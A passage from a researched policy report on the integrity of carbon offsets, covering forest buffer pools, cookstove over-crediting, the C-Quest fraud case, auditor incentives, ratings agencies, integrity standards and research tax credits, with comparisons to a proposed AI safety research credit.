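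Only two of those fires had official loss figures, so the team based most of its estimate on satellite maps and comparisons with similar fires. Its assumptions were cautious, though. It estimated that three of the projects lost 4.3 to 5.5 million tonnes, while the Climate Trust, a nonprofit that works on offset projects, put their losses at 6.8 million.

Badgley and Cullenward (2022), in *California forest carbon buffer pool update*, called the pool "effectively insolvent". It still had credits to cover losses, because CARB can use any credit in the pool for any kind of loss. But if fires continued at the same rate for 100 years, they would destroy roughly 57 to 68 million credits' worth of carbon, about twice everything in the pool. This projection is crude because two exceptionally bad fire seasons caused most of the losses, though a warming climate is making such seasons more common.

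The contribution rates have little to do with measured risk. A project contributes 2 to 4 percent of its credits for wildfire whether it is in the dry West or in upstate New York. The team could find no analysis that justified the rates, and the news site Grist reported that a growing number of forest ecologists and other experts thought the pool had never had a sound scientific basis. Owners who reduce fire risk can contribute at the lower rate, but credited projects on average did not reduce the fuel in their forests between 2016 and 2020.

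*California's shrinking buffer pool* (Badgley, 2024) later reported official figures showing that the pool lost more than 3.4 million credits in the last quarter of 2023 and another 0.97 million in the first quarter of 2024. The Climate Trust had argued that new projects in places that rarely burn, such as coastal Alaska, could refill it. These projects would help if they contributed more credits than they eventually lost, but each one also adds carbon for the pool to insure.

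### Selection made the insurance weaker too

Tanoak forests in the Southern Cascades hold an average of 192 tonnes an acre, far above the regional average, so they earn a lot of upfront credits. But tanoak is also the species hit hardest by sudden oak death, an invasive disease spreading through California and Oregon. The owners who gained most from the crediting rule therefore brought an unusually large disease risk into the insurance pool.

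Projects contribute 3 percent of their credits to a reserve that must cover losses from all diseases and insects for a century. If sudden oak death killed half the tanoak in the projects with cooler climates, the loss would use up 82 percent of that reserve. If it killed 80 percent of the tanoak in all 20 affected projects, the loss would equal 159 percent of the reserve. These scenarios are not forecasts, but they cover only one disease and one species.

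Another problem is that the pool covers losses from all the standing trees, while owners contribute only a share of their credits, which represent the carbon above the baseline. The owner with 10,000 acres and 287,000 credits would add about 43,000 credits to the pool if she contributed 15 percent. Her forest holds about 1.5 million tonnes, so a fire that released a tenth of it would take about 150,000 credits from the pool, three and a half times what she contributed. In a sample of 74 projects, contributions came to 16.8 percent of the credits but only 4.5 percent of the carbon in the trees.

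Finally, the owner also has to stay solvent for a century. Most projects rely on an agreement between the landowner and CARB, and bankruptcy can cancel the owner's obligations. Projects contribute at most 9 percent of their credits to cover this and other financial and management risks. An analysis of large American companies suggests that even those with the highest credit rating have about a 20 percent chance of defaulting within 100 years, and some forest projects belong to companies that exist only to run them.

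## Cookstoves: self-reported use and auditors paid by the seller

A cookstove project earns credits for how people cook in thousands of private kitchens. The developer usually learns this by asking them, whereas foresters can measure the trees in a Californian forest project.

*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) reports that about 2.4 billion people cook with smoky solid fuels or kerosene, which contributes to 2 to 3 million early deaths a year. Developers distribute stoves that burn less wood or charcoal, or run on a cleaner fuel such as gas or ethanol, and earn credits for the emissions this avoids. Most projects replace open fires or basic stoves with better wood stoves. By May 2023, cookstove projects had earned about 79 million credits on the voluntary market.

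### How a stove becomes credits

A stove that nobody uses saves nothing, so the developer has to estimate how many households still use theirs, and how often. Many households also keep cooking on the old stove alongside the new one, which researchers call *stacking*. The developer then needs to know how much wood the new stove saves and what share of that wood would not have grown back. (Trees that regrow take carbon dioxide out of the air again, so a project should earn credits only for wood that would not have regrown.)

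The developer multiplies these quantities together, then multiplies the result by the carbon dioxide that a tonne of burning wood releases, which is about 1.75 tonnes. Suppose a developer hands out 10,000 stoves and sets each quantity 25 percent too high:

| Quantity | Developer's figure | True figure | Overstatement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves still in use | 90% | 72% | 1.25 times |
| Days of use per year | 300 | 240 | 1.56 times |
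| Wood saved per day if the old stove stays cold | 3 kg | 2.4 kg | 1.95 times |
| Share of that saving left after stacking | 100% | 80% | 2.44 times |
| Share of the wood that would not have regrown | 75% | 60% | 3.05 times |

The developer earns about 10,600 credits a year instead of about 3,500. An auditor who considered its figures one at a time would find few of them absurd.

### Fifty-one projects recalculated

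Gill-Wiehl and her co-authors repeated this kind of calculation for 51 real projects in 25 countries. They picked the largest projects in the countries with the most cookstove credits and added some smaller ones at random. Where a project relied on surveys, they replaced its answers with results from independent field studies of similar stoves:

| | Projects reported | Field studies found |
|---|---|---|
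| Stoves in use | 86% | 58% |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% |
| Meals that also involved the old stove | 2% | 68% |

The 51 projects had earned 26.7 million credits, but the team estimated that they had cut emissions by only 2.9 million tonnes. That is over-crediting by a factor of 9.2 (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5). This estimate should not count as independent support for the 10.8 percent achievement ratio that Probst and colleagues gave for cookstoves, because 51 of the 52 projects behind that ratio appear to be the same ones.

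The largest single error was in the share of wood that would not have regrown, which alone inflated credits by a factor of 1.7. Estimates of how many stoves were in use, how often people used them and how much fuel they burned each added a factor of about 1.4. Projects that replaced charcoal also overstated how much wood it takes to make charcoal. An error in the other direction came from an early agreement that barred the CDM from crediting reduced deforestation. Because of that agreement, the CDM's cookstove methods calculate credits as if households would otherwise have burned a fossil fuel, which understates the emissions from wood.

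Multiplying the separate factors together gives about 4.6, half the overall figure, probably because the same projects tended to have several large errors at once.

The rules left much of this to the developers. Researchers had published good estimates of wood regrowth eight years earlier, but every project in the sample used a higher figure, three times as high on average. Some projects recorded how much fuel households bought but left those records out of their calculations. An honest developer might have misjudged one of these quantities, but random mistakes would not all favour the seller.

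The analysis's main weakness is that it applies results from other places to these projects. A developer that trained its customers well and repaired broken stoves might have had 86 percent of its stoves in use, and the method would still have lowered its figure. This matters less for the total than for any single project. The analysis also leaves out additionality and leakage, which could make the true over-crediting worse.

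Aung and colleagues (2016) measured fuel savings directly in a randomised trial of 187 households in rural India, which either received a stove approved under the CDM or kept cooking as before. Fuelwood use fell by about half a kilogram a day in both groups, probably because of the season, and the new stoves made no significant difference. A developer that measured only the households with new stoves, before and after, could have attributed the whole fall to the stoves. Forty percent of those households were still using their traditional stoves. The trial was small and covered one type of stove, so it can't rule out a modest saving, but it did not find the saving that the credits assumed.

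### Surveys, scales and meters

Over-crediting varied greatly with how a project measured use:

| How the project tracked use | Stove | Over-crediting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys (CDM method) | Improved wood stove | 23.5 |
| Surveys (Gold Standard's simplified method) | Improved wood stove | 19.8 |
| Surveys, plus weighing fuel in some kitchens | Improved wood stove | 8.9 |
| Surveys, plus weighing fuel in some kitchens | Bottled gas | 5.9 |
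| Meters or fuel sales | Wood pellets | 1.5 |

The default survey in the CDM method asks whether a household used the new stove in the last week or month. If the answer is yes, the developer earns credits as if the household used it all the time for the next one or two years, or fewer credits if the household says it also used the old stove. The person asking works for the company that supplied the stove, and people tend to give the answer they think a visitor wants. Earlier research found that this tendency can double reported use.

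Weighing a household's fuel over several days is better because it picks up wood burned in the old stove, but people may use the new stove more while project staff are in the kitchen. Developers also only have to weigh fuel every two years, in a sample of homes, even though cooking changes with the seasons.

A meter or a sales record covers every household all year. The developer starts with the fuel that people burned in the new stove and calculates how much wood or charcoal would have produced the same heat. A stove that nobody uses burns no fuel and earns no credits, so the developer doesn't have to guess separately how many stoves are in use or how often.

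A meter on the stove leaves two errors uncorrected. It can't show how much of the saved wood would have regrown, or whether a household is cooking more than it used to, as often happens when people get a second, cheaper burner. If a family needed 8 units of heat a day before and now uses 10 on the new stove, the developer earns credits for replacing 10.

The figure of 1.5 is also less certain than it looks. It comes from three pellet projects that had not yet received any credits, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues reasonably accepted the metered data as accurate and corrected the survey data from other projects, but this guaranteed that metered projects would do well on the metered quantities.

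### What the industry replied

Soon after the paper came out, four cookstove specialists, including one from the stove company Hestian, published an open letter titled *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* (Roth, Masera and colleagues, 2024). They agreed that many projects were receiving too many credits and that the methods urgently needed to improve. But they objected to Gill-Wiehl and her co-authors' proposal that carbon money go only to stoves clean enough to meet World Health Organization standards, such as electric, gas and ethanol ones. In late 2022, just 43 of 992 registered project activities supplied only stoves and fuels that clean.

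A family that gathers its own wood may not be able to pay for gas every month, so the objection is serious. But it concerns which stoves deserve funding, and the accounting could improve whichever stoves are funded. A wood-stove project could continue and use conservative figures from published research at no cost, but it would have to charge much more per credit, as an accurately credited forest project would.

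The collapse of KOKO Networks in January 2026 shows how heavily a company can depend on the number of credits it can sell. KOKO sold ethanol and stoves to about 1.3 million households in Kenya. A critic quoted in Down To Earth's *Kenya’s latest carbon credit crackdown reveals questionable practices, players’ sneaky ways* said the company subsidised its fuel by 25 to 40 percent and its stoves by 85 percent, and relied on credits to make up the difference. Kenya's government refused to authorise the export of as many credits as KOKO wanted to sell. A minister said that one company could not take the country's entire allocation, according to TechCabal's *Koko’s collapse exposes fault lines in Kenya’s carbon market* (2026).

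*Fake green economy* (Robson, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the critic also claimed KOKO's credit numbers were inflated, which the company denied. Whoever is right about the numbers, KOKO had a good claim to additionality, since its prices depended on credits and it folded without them. Carbon finance is still a major source of hope for cleaner cooking in Africa, where nearly a billion people use charcoal or firewood every day (Olingo, 2026, *Carbon credit financing emerges as Africa’s biggest bet for expanding clean cooking*).

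### The C-Quest case

Most of the over-crediting in the 51 projects was probably legal, because the methods allowed it. The US government's case over C-Quest Capital, one of the largest cookstove developers, is about credits the company allegedly could not have earned even under those generous methods.

In October 2024, prosecutors in New York unsealed fraud charges against Kenneth Newcombe, C-Quest's founder and former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, who had led its carbon accounting. *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the allegations. In August 2021, according to the indictment, surveys in Malawi and Zambia showed about half the emission reductions the company had expected. Newcombe allegedly wrote, "This is a disaster for us." Goswami allegedly replied that the only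 option was to "revise" the results. The executives allegedly had an outsider fill in false survey forms.

Prosecutors also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as working. Fixing only the sampled stoves costs little but inflates credits for the whole project. If a developer surveys 200 stoves to represent 100,000 and finds 60 broken, it should earn credits for 70,000. If employees fix those 60 before filling in the forms, it earns credits for all 100,000, although nearly 30,000 are still broken.

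According to the indictment, the scheme brought in millions of extra credits, worth tens of millions of dollars, and helped secure an investment of more than $100 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US commodity markets, brought a separate civil case against Newcombe. This was among the agency's first actions of this kind against a carbon credit developer, according to the law firm Willkie Farr (2024).

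Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, commodities fraud and securities fraud, and agreed to cooperate. OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives* reported that Newcombe's spokesperson denied the charges. Steele's plea doesn't establish the guilt of the other two men, who are presumed innocent.

Prosecutors chose not to charge C-Quest Capital, because it had reported the misconduct before they knew of it and had agreed to cancel as many credits as it had improperly obtained. Verra cancelled five million credits (Keating, *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*). C-Quest filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

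The criminal case has moved slowly. In December 2024 a judge delayed the trial while Newcombe had cancer treatment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up the case, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). No trial or verdict appears to have followed by October 2026. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* lists nothing after the indictment, but it is incomplete because it also omits these two rulings.

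### Why auditors let the numbers through

Auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed the approved method. If the method allows an outdated figure for wood regrowth, an auditor who sees that figure has no error to report. False survey forms are also hard to detect by reviewing paperwork, because the number of credits claimed will match the forms.

Auditors also have little reason to check more closely, since developers choose and pay them. Gill-Wiehl and her co-authors point out that this may conflict with an international standard that requires auditors to be impartial. An auditor who rejects a developer's numbers may lose that client, and other developers may hear about it. The auditor will probably never face a second check for accepting them. Buyers often turn to ratings agencies for a second opinion.

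In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for the same problem among factories in Gujarat, India. The state already required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent.

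The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, carried on hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings, known as back-checks.
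- In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that matched the back-checks.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Firms that audited factories in both groups at the same time were more truthful where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Although only the auditing had changed, the factories also polluted less. The average fall was modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

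The auditors got the new rules as a package, so it is hard to say how much each rule contributed. Paying auditors centrally, for example, might not work if nobody repeats the measurements.

Carbon markets could adopt the whole package and pay for it with a small levy on each credit. An independent body would be a better choice than a standard setter that earns fees on credits to assign the auditors. Back-checks would suit cookstoves fairly well. A second team could visit a random sample of homes unannounced and count the working stoves, which would make it much riskier to repair only the surveyed stoves.

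Back-checks work best on things somebody can measure twice, such as chimney emissions, but they can't test additionality. With AI safety credits, a second auditor could confirm that a laboratory had run the experiments it reported, but not that it would have skipped them without the money.

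## Ratings agencies and integrity standards after the scandals

A buyer can't rely on an auditor to judge whether an approved method is sound or whether a particular project deserves its credits. Ratings agencies sell opinions on individual projects. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) decides which crediting programmes and methods meet its standard, and the Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative (VCMI) advises companies on what they can claim about the credits they buy. Verra has also rewritten its rules for forest projects, and the United Nations has set up a successor to the Clean Development Mechanism.

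### Second opinions for buyers

The best-known ratings agencies are Sylvera, BeZero and Calyx Global. They earn most of their money from subscriptions, according to *Carbon Credit Rating Firms Seek to Boost Buyers Confidence*, and sell their reports to prospective buyers. This gives them more incentive than auditors to report a credit's faults, because buyers want to know about them.

Developers have started to pay for ratings too. Loffler and Joshi (2025), in *2025 State of Integrity in the Global Carbon-Credit Market*, report that some commission a preliminary rating before they look for finance or register a project. (Both work for MSCI, a financial data company that sells carbon ratings.) An early rating can help a developer fix a weak project before it sells anything. But a developer who pays for a rating has the same interest in a lenient result as one who pays an auditor.

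The agencies differ in how they combine a project's risks into one grade. If a wind farm would have been built without the income from credits, its credits are worthless, even if its records are perfect. *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego 2023), a study funded by Carbon Market Watch, compared how four agencies grade such projects. Calyx and a smaller firm, Renoster, never let the overall grade exceed the additionality score. Sylvera gave these projects its lowest grade or, in at most a tenth of cases, its second lowest. BeZero could grade them as high as BB, the fifth-highest of its eight grades, but gave most of them a B or C.

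The agencies' letter grades are not comparable either. A "B" is the fourth-best of ten grades at Calyx but the sixth-best of eight at BeZero and Sylvera.

### The same forest, rated high and low

Wawrzynowicz and colleagues found six forest projects that Sylvera, BeZero and Calyx had all rated by June 2023. Here are the three with the clearest differences, using the simplified scales that Sylvera and Calyx show the public:

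| Project | Sylvera (Tier 1 to Tier 3) | BeZero (AAA to D) | Calyx (A to E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecomapua, Brazil | Tier 1 | C | D |
| Keo Seima, Cambodia | Tier 1, under review | A | E |
| Mai Ndombe, Democratic Republic of Congo | Tier 2, under review | B | E |

Simplified scales can exaggerate small differences, but they can't explain why one agency put Ecomapua in its top group while the other two put it near the bottom. The agencies agreed more closely on the other three projects, two of which got low grades from every agency.

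Six projects are too few to show how often the agencies disagree, and no larger comparison appears to have followed. Sylvera responded to the findings by pointing out that the company was only three years old, according to Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims*. The disagreements have continued. In February 2026, Calyx Global (2026) explained why its ratings differ from its rivals'. One reason is that it scores the risk of non-additionality separately from the risk of over-crediting.

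The study can't show which agency was right. Wawrzynowicz and colleagues called Calyx's approach "rigorous" and those of BeZero and Sylvera "adequate", but they based these judgments on written frameworks, questionnaires and a one-hour interview with each firm. They did not check the agencies' data, models or calculations. Calyx gave its lowest grade to five of the six projects, which makes it strict but not necessarily accurate. A better test would compare each agency's grades with how much forest the projects actually saved.

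The carbon ratings agencies disagree this much even though they all use the same unit, a tonne of carbon dioxide. Anyone rating AI safety credits would first have to decide what counts as a unit of safety research.

### Do better ratings earn better prices?

Buyers seem to pay attention to ratings. MSCI tracks one price index for credits it rates BBB or above and another for those it rates BB or below. The first index was about twice as high as the second in 2024 and more than four times as high by mid-2025. Some of this gap may reflect the types of project in each index, but higher-rated credits also sell for more within the same type. Among REDD+ projects that protect forest from unplanned clearing, moving up one rating band added about $6 a tonne in 2025, up from $3 in 2024. For cookstoves it added about $2. Prices still varied widely within each band.

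This is evidence that buyers believe the ratings, or at least don't want to be caught with badly rated credits, but not that the ratings are correct. Most buyers still haven't become very selective, since credits rated BBB or above made up just over 35 percent of those used in the first half of 2025, up from 25 percent in 2022.

A higher price can still encourage a developer to be more careful. Loffler and Joshi describe a REDD+ project that cut its baseline deforestation rate from 2.5 percent a year to 1.26 percent, in line with independent observations, and whose MSCI rating rose from B to A. If the project was actually losing 0.2 percent of its forest a year, the lower baseline would reduce its credits by 54 percent. It would need to charge about 2.2 times as much per credit to earn the same income, which is possible if highly rated credits sell for several times the price of poorly rated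 ones.

Planned cookstove projects also use more realistic assumptions than registered ones. Among registered projects, 63 percent assumed a share of non-regrowing wood at least double MSCI's benchmark, compared with 23 percent of planned projects. However, another 59 percent of planned projects assumed between 1.5 and 2 times the benchmark, so most developers were still choosing figures that would earn them too many credits.

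### A label for programmes and methods

The Integrity Council has ten Core Carbon Principles, which cover matters such as governance, additionality and permanence. It doesn't rate individual projects. A credit can carry the Council's label only if the Council has approved both the programme that issued the credit and the method the project used.

The first condition excluded very little at first. By June 2024 the Council had approved five programmes, which together had 98 percent of the market, according to S&P Global (2024). The second condition has excluded more. S&P Global reported that by January 2025 the Council had approved 16 methods and rejected 17, with 61 awaiting a decision. By the middle of 2025 it had approved 28 methods.

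The rejected methods included existing renewable power methods, which the Council judged too weak on additionality. Verra withdrew its old REDD+ methods and one cookstove method from consideration, according to Calyx Global, so credits from those can't carry the label either. The Council has approved some landfill gas methods. In 2025 it also approved cookstove methods from Verra and Gold Standard, provided that projects use up-to-date local figures for wood regrowth and monitor stove use more strictly. Those conditions address two of the errors that Gill-Wiehl and her co-authors found in older cookstove projects. The Council was still rejecting methods in May 2026, when it approved one, failed two and said that two more could pass with changes, as reported in Carbon Pulse's *ICVCM approves Qatar-based standard body for CCP label* (2026).

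In July 2026 the Council's chief executive said the label covered at least 13 percent of newly issued credits (Carbon Pulse, *CCP label now applies to at least 13% of fresh carbon credit*, 2026). Most new credits therefore lack it, though the Council has not necessarily rejected them all. Its chief executive, Amy Merrill, told S&P Global in 2025 that some large programmes had submitted little for assessment because they were first moving projects to new methods.

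Is a labelled credit better? MSCI had rated about 100 projects with approved methods by August 2025:

| MSCI rating | All rated projects | Projects with approved methods |
|---|---|---|
| A or above | 11% | 34% |
| BBB | 16% | 16% |
| BB or B | 51% | 50% |
| CCC | 22% | None |

The label seems to keep out the worst projects, but half of the approved projects were still rated below BBB, the lowest rating MSCI considers high-integrity. A developer can use a sound method and still choose favourable figures, or run a project that didn't need the money. The comparison is not fully independent, because MSCI's ratings draw on some of the same industry standards as the label.

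The evidence on prices is mixed. In January 2025 some traders told S&P Global that labelled credits earned no premium, and a developer in Turkey was quoting similar prices for landfill gas credits with and without the label. ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles at the heart of market transformation* later claimed an average premium of up to 25 percent. Even that wouldn't make up for much stricter accounting, because a developer that loses half its credits by switching to an approved method needs to double its price to earn the same revenue.

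### Rules for what buyers claim

The Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative sets rules for companies that buy credits. Its claims code requires a company to set targets for its own emissions and show progress towards them before it advertises its purchases. The credits are meant to add to the company's own cuts, not replace them. If companies follow the code, a bad credit wastes their money but doesn't add emissions.

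Like the Integrity Council, the Initiative is a nonprofit that has relied mostly on grants, so neither depends on sellers the way auditors do. But the code is voluntary, and companies also get advice from other bodies that set climate standards. IFAC (2025), the international federation of accountants, found it was still unclear what companies could claim and how they could use credits towards net-zero targets, and argued that this uncertainty was reducing demand.

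In 2025, the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, reviewed the studies behind a claim sometimes made by supporters of the market, that companies that buy credits also cut their own emissions faster. None of the studies could show that buying credits caused the faster cuts, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Legal framework for the possible use of international credits* (2026). Companies that care about the climate may be more likely both to buy credits and to cut their emissions quickly.

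### Verra takes the baseline away from developers

Under VM0048, Verra's new method for forest projects, developers no longer make the deforestation forecast themselves. Verra released the method in November 2023, and the Integrity Council has approved it. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) explains in detail how it works. Calyx knows these projects well, but it sells ratings of them and benefits when buyers regain interest in REDD+.

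Data providers working for Verra first calculate how much forest a whole country or state has been losing. They then map where future clearing is most likely, using factors such as past clearing and the distance to roads, rivers and towns. Each project gets a share of the expected loss based on the risk on its land. Because the total is fixed, raising one project's baseline lowers the expected loss somewhere else.

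The developer of the hypothetical 100,000-hectare project forecast a loss of 1,200 hectares a year. If the surrounding state has been losing 50,000 hectares a year and 1 percent of the mapped risk is in the project forest, the baseline is now 500 hectares a year. If the project loses 200 hectares a year, it earns 120,000 credits a year instead of 400,000.

That may still be too many, because the baseline is an average of past years. Calyx says Verra uses a ten-year period, but Swinfield and colleagues say it is five or six years. If clearing across the state has since fallen by a fifth, the project forest would have lost only 400 hectares without protection, and the right number of credits is 80,000. Swinfield and colleagues cite research which found that actual deforestation in places with no such programme differed from forecasts of this kind by as much as 100 percent.

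These errors may not be random, so they may not cancel out across many projects. Swinfield and colleagues warn that governments might be more likely to join when they expect deforestation to fall anyway. Verra now replaces baselines every six years instead of every ten, which gives errors less time to build up.

Developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and measure how much forest their own project loses. The maps can also overstate the danger to land with strong legal protection, such as a well-guarded reserve beside an area where farmers are clearing forest.

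### Slow progress to the first credits

When Calyx published its account in April 2026, Verra was about to issue the first credits under VM0048, two and a half years after releasing it. Final maps existed only for Peru and five Brazilian states. All 97 existing projects of this type must eventually switch, but a project can use its old baseline one more time if it applies for verification within six months of the map's release. This gives the developers with the most to lose from the new maps the strongest reason to apply early. Some projects used this option. Nine projects across Peru and three of the Brazilian states had applied for verification, and Calyx expected only three of the nine to use the new maps.

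Calyx estimated that 15 established Brazilian projects would earn about 40 percent fewer credits on average with the new maps. Almost half could lose 50 percent or more, and some could lose over 90 percent. Whether that is enough depends on how inflated the old baselines were. The average project in Swinfield's synthesis had received about four times as many credits as it should have. A 40 percent cut would still leave such a project with about 2.4 times as many as it should have. The Brazilian projects' baselines may have been less inflated, since some of the best projects Tang's team studied were in Brazil.

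Calyx also reported that Verra's maps closely matched its own assessments. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because both rely on many of the same variables and could make the same mistakes. Comparing the maps with actual deforestation in similar unprotected forests would be a better check.

### The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism

The Paris Agreement lets a country count emission cuts that it pays for in another country. It also created a mechanism run by the United Nations, modelled on the CDM, to issue credits for individual projects. Governments agreed its main rules in Glasgow in 2021.

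A developer still has to show that the project would not have happened without credits. The project must also go beyond what the law requires, taking all relevant national policies into account, and must not lock in polluting technology. Baseline rules are tougher than before. A method can set the baseline using the best available technology, an ambitious benchmark, or past emissions adjusted downward.

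A stricter baseline reduces over-crediting for projects that needed the money, but officials still have to exclude projects that would have gone ahead anyway, such as many Indian and Chinese wind farms.

The Paris rules also require a *corresponding adjustment* to prevent double counting. A country that exports a credit that counts towards another country's target has to add the same tonne back to its own emissions. This works much like Joint Implementation and has the same weakness, which is that a country with an easy target may lose nothing by exporting worthless credits.

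The mechanism's first projects come from the CDM, and transition rules let them keep their old methods. Carbon Market Watch analysed the first to transfer, a cookstove programme in Myanmar, and concluded that it was set to receive 26 times as many credits as the scientific literature supports. Carbon Market Watch campaigns against offsetting, but its figure is close to what Gill-Wiehl and her co-authors found for improved wood stoves under one of the CDM's survey-based methods.

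In October 2025, the mechanism's governing body adopted permanence requirements looser than those its expert panel had unanimously recommended. Carbon Market Watch blames lobbying by groups with a financial interest.

### Are the problems fixable?

Reformers can point to some improvements besides VM0048 and the conditions on cookstove labels. The offsetting scheme for international airlines has excluded large renewable power projects, individual REDD+ projects and some kinds of cookstove project for 2024 to 2026. MSCI rated more than 40 percent of planned projects BBB or better, compared with 27 percent of registered ones, though ratings of planned projects are only predictions.

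Romm and colleagues are much more pessimistic. Their 2025 review of 25 years of evidence concludes that many of the most popular types of project have "intractable" quality problems. They doubt the latest reforms mainly because programmes have tried many times to fix additionality, leakage, double counting, permanence and auditing, and quality has remained poor. According to *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments*, they conclude that the problems are persistent and structurally difficult to resolve.

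Past failures don't prove that the next reform will fail. Nitric acid plants and metered cookstoves show that some errors shrink a lot when a scheme uses a fixed benchmark or measures the right thing. But most of the new rules correct errors like these, such as an inflated forecast or an outdated figure for wood regrowth. They do much less about a seller who knows whether the project needs the money and has no reason to tell the truth. Where that is the main problem, Romm and colleagues have the better argument, and the most reliable reform has been to exclude those project types.

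### Certifying only after results are in

Swinfield and colleagues prefer to issue forest credits only after comparing each project with real control areas, which would replace the forecast with something closer to a measurement. Newer methods for tree planting and forest management have begun to do this, but the methods for tropical deforestation have not.

A group at the University of Cambridge, which includes some of the researchers behind Swinfield's synthesis, has designed such a system. It is called PACT, for "permanent additional carbon tonne". Jaffer, Dales and colleagues (2024), in *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets*, give the formula as

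credits = (A − L) × eP

A is the project's additional carbon benefit compared with its control areas, and L is leakage. The last term, eP ("equivalent permanence"), reduces the credits for storage that may not last, so that one credit represents the same benefit as storing a tonne forever. For example, a project that saves 100,000 tonnes, causes 20,000 tonnes of leakage and has an eP of 0.35 earns 28,000 credits.

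Jaffer and colleagues used this approach to compare what buyers really pay for a permanent tonne:

| Project | Price per credit | Net benefit per credit, in tonnes | Equivalent permanence | Price per permanent tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climeworks (captures carbon dioxide from air) | £900 | 1 | 1 | £900 |
| African rainforest conservation | £5.80 | 0.23 | 0.35 | £73 |
| Mexican tree planting | £17.50 | 0.48 | 0.36 | £101 |
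| Ecuadorian rainforest conservation | £15 | 0 | 0.20 | No price, since it had no effect |

The African project still looks like good value, but it costs about twelve times as much as its buyers thought. The Ecuadorian credits were worthless. With a letter grade, buyers would have known which project was riskier, but they could still have counted a badly rated credit as a full tonne. Under PACT, the weaker project gets fewer credits.

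This approach still involves some guesswork. The permanence term depends on a deliberately cautious forecast of how quickly the stored carbon will escape. Unobserved confounders could also distort the comparison with control areas. Carbon Pulse's *Nature-based offsets often unable to show real emissions impact, study finds* (2026) reports a study's stronger claim that there are fundamental limits to proving what caused a change in such complex systems. Swinfield and colleagues reply to such doubts by citing tests on simulated landscapes, where the true effect is known and the comparison methods performed reliably. They accept that estimates for individual projects will remain uncertain, and suggest that buyers spread their purchases across several projects or that programmes issue fewer credits to be safe.

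The system also moves risk onto developers, which may be one reason programmes haven't adopted it for deforestation. Suppose the price of beef falls and farmers everywhere clear less land. Similar unprotected forest now loses only 250 hectares a year, while the hypothetical project still loses 200. It has saved 50 hectares, so it earns 20,000 credits instead of 80,000, even though it employed the same rangers at the same wages. A developer would need a much higher price for credits like these, or a buyer willing to share the risk, before it could borrow against them.

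## Tax credits for research, and the proposed version for AI safety

For decades, governments have paid companies to do more research, mostly by cutting their taxes. These incentives face the same additionality problem as carbon programmes. In March 2025 an American advocacy group proposed a research tax credit for AI safety.

### Paying for all research, or only for the increase

A *volume credit* pays a company a fixed share of everything it spends on qualifying research. An *incremental credit* pays only for spending above a base, which stands in for what the company would have spent without the credit. If r is the credit rate, S is the company's spending and B is the base, then

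volume credit = r × S

incremental credit = r × (S − B)

Suppose a company would spend $95 million on research without a credit and spends $100 million with one. A 10 percent volume credit costs the government $10 million, nearly all of it for research that would have happened anyway. An incremental credit at the same rate, with a base of $95 million, costs $500,000. Either way, the company earns ten cents for each extra dollar it spends, so both credits should affect its decision equally.

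The incremental credit is the better deal if the government knows the right base, but it doesn't, so it usually estimates one from the company's past spending. In 1981 the United States began paying companies 25 percent of their research spending above their average for the previous three years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) explains why companies disliked this formula. An extra dollar of research raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. A company whose spending stayed above the base therefore gained 25 cents at once, then lost about 8 cents a year for three years. It came out ahead only because it received the money early, which was worth about 4 cents at an interest rate of 10 percent.

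Congress changed the formula in 1989. The main credit now pays 20 percent of research spending above a base that depends on the company's sales, but the base can't be less than half of what the company currently spends on research. Nearly all companies are at that floor, so they get 10 percent of everything they spend. Most companies prefer a simpler credit of 14 percent on spending above half of their recent average, which is worth about 8 percent after allowing for the fact that spending more now raises the base in later years. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the American credit targets extra research no better than a flat credit on all research would.

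The credit may still be worth having. The same analysis puts the average effective rate at 8.2 percent and estimates that the credit raises research spending by between 8.6 and 34.3 percent, depending on how strongly companies respond to the cost of research. On those figures, only about 8 to 26 percent of the research companies claim for is additional, which is no better than the achievement ratios for cookstoves and avoided deforestation. But because the government pays about 8 cents for each dollar claimed, it gets roughly $1 to $3 of extra research for every dollar of tax it gives up. Carbon offsets leave no such room for credits that aren't additional, because each credit lets its buyer emit a whole tonne.

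That calculation assumes companies did the research they reported, and it measures spending rather than results. Wages make up about 70 percent of the costs American companies claim, so some of the money may raise researchers' pay instead of funding more research. This could be a particular problem in AI safety, which has few qualified people.

### Chinese companies that relabeled other costs

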